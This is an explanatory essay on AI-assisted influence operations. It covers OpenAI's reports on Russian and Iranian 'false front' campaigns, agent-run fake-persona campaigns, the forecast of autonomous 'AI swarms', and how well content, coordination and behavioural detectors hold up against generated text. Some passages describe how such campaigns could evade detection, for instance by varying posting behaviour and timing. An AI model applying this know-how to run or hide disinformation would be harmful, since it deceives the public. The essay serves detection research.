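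On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. It rated the Russian operation 5, the highest it has given so far, and the Iranian one 4. It had rated an earlier Iranian campaign 1, meaning activity on one platform that few real people passed on. That campaign's tweets typically drew 150 to 350 views and no likes.

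The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, controlled a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was invented, but its employees were real people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). Much of what the center published was original research by these employees (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so a search for AI text or copied wording would have found little there. Copied wording would have been much easier to find at the Burke Institute, where OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined had been copied.

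The operators also made fakes. Johnson describes an audio clip in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to announce that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The operators also said they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, to ask them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish report then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who supported Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

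The operation received its rating because the politician responded. The response shows that the story spread, but not how many people it persuaded. OpenAI also found that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their own reports are unreliable evidence of impact.

The Iranian operation depended more on generated text. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of them. Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years earlier. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm.

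The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments only 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used the same model for both, so the articles probably did better because editors gave them an audience, which the comments had to attract on their own.

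OpenAI's wider record fits this explanation. Over two and a half years it has exposed 30 covert operations, and those that got stories into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had already said that AI does not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI sees only operators who used its products, and it has an interest in describing AI as only a modest help to them. But the pattern is a problem for every detector that examines accounts, because a planted article or a forged email may need hardly any accounts.

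### What an AI company can see

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI a description of the operation in the operators' own words. Linvill told NPR that this attempt to save work helped get them caught. Social media platforms would not normally see such reports.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives a similar view of the Chinese campaign about American data centres. The operators asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports and to write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. DiResta adds that OpenAI linked them to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients. She thinks the network overlaps with the one X announced in August. If she is right, X could count the accounts and OpenAI could describe the people behind them, but the two announcements came nearly three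 months apart.

| Evidence | AI company | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, drafts and internal reports | Yes, if the operators use its model | No |
| Logins and devices | Only for its own service | Only for its own service |
| Published posts and their audience | Only what is public | Yes, on its own service |
| Plans that cover several platforms | Sometimes, from the operators' requests | Rarely |
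| Text from another company's model | No | Yes, but not which model wrote it |

AI companies also have blind spots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operator who had moved between AI companies' models. OpenAI recognised the operator as one it had already disrupted only because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published details of the operation. The Council on Foreign Relations has published an argument that AI companies should report threats as routinely as social media companies do.

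Sharing reports would not help with open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out that nobody can shut down a model that runs on private hardware. The model's developer also cannot read the operators' drafts, so platforms are again the main source of evidence for these campaigns.

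### Swarms of AI personas

Operators have already begun to use open models in this way. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported on campaigns run with AI agents, programs that use a model to operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted about politics, with little human involvement. Their sources were unnamed US officials and security researchers, who called the campaigns crude.

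Investigators concluded that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing and traced two others to private companies in Israel. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* reports that the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans, had nearly 80,000 followers, but does not say how many were genuine. One of the Israeli campaigns created thousands of accounts, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. A classifier built to look for a single political line would have trouble with that campaign.

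Social media companies, US intelligence and security researchers detected these campaigns, but nobody has published which signals revealed them. It is therefore unclear whether the detections came from coordination analysis, account records or outside tips.

Some researchers expect much more capable systems. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents with five properties:

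- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work on several platforms.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, distinguishes swarms from botnets and from sets of invented personas that people still direct. By that standard, fox8 was a botnet that used a language model. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 come closest to a swarm, because software handled every stage, but the published reports do not show that the agents remembered earlier conversations or learned from what their audience liked. The paper likewise concludes that the components are emerging but that wide use of fully autonomous swarms is unproven.

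The forecast combines abilities that researchers have mostly studied separately. Language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory settings, and agents can now plan, remember and communicate with one another. Schroeder and colleagues infer that one operator could run thousands of personas that test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones. They also suggest that groups of agents might develop their own norms and then suddenly abandon them, which would leave investigators no central instructions to trace.

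Schroeder and colleagues present the political harms as conditional, and their own historical example also suggests caution. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the cost and slowness that limited such campaigns. That is plausible for producing posts, but OpenAI's cases suggest that getting people to read them is harder.

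The most important prediction for detection is that swarms will vary their behaviour as well as their words. Standard coordination analysis might not connect agents whose slang and posting rhythms differ. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend constant monitoring for unusual coordination, but they expect operators to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They want monitoring to make operations more expensive and riskier, but do not expect it to stop all of them.

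### Does the case for content features weaken?

Language models do weaken the case for features based on wording. Operators have used them to hide their first language and to satisfy editors, and the text detectors of 2023 failed outside the laboratory. But none of this evidence comes from testing a content classifier like the one Alizadeh and colleagues built. Such a classifier looks for posts that resemble a known operation's, whoever or whatever wrote them, and generated posts may well resemble one another if they come from the same model and instructions. The narrow spread of the fox8 accounts' scores hints at this, although Yang and Menczer did not test it.

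Content classifiers can also use features other than wording. The best Llama 2 model of Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara used only hashtags, websites and mentioned accounts. If an operation still needs to share a link, rewriting the sentences around it would not affect such a classifier.

Unsupervised methods also become less effective where they rely on similar text. Text similarity was one of the five signals in Luceri and colleagues' fused network, and Smith, Ehrett and Warren used copied tweets as one of their warning signs. Methods based on links, repeated targets or mutual boosting should be affected less. Generated media can occasionally add a signal, as AI voice-overs did in Luceri and colleagues' TikTok study.

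Behaviour looks like a more durable signal than wording, but the evidence comes mostly from campaigns that people ran. Schneider and colleagues found that behaviour was a better signal than text for Reddit accounts active between 2015 and 2018. The timing detector that Tian and Rizoiu transferred from Twitter to Reddit relied largely on accounts posting during Moscow office hours, which a program doesn't have to do. An agent that posted around the clock would avoid that pattern, but the lack of any break for sleep might also give it away.

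No published study appears to have compared content classifiers and coordination networks on an influence operation whose posts came mostly from a language model. Such a study would need labelled examples, and platforms have largely stopped publishing them. AI companies now hold some of the best ones, because they can match an operator's drafts to the posts that later appeared. If they shared those drafts, researchers could train classifiers on recent generated text, but only from operators who used the companies' services rather than open models.
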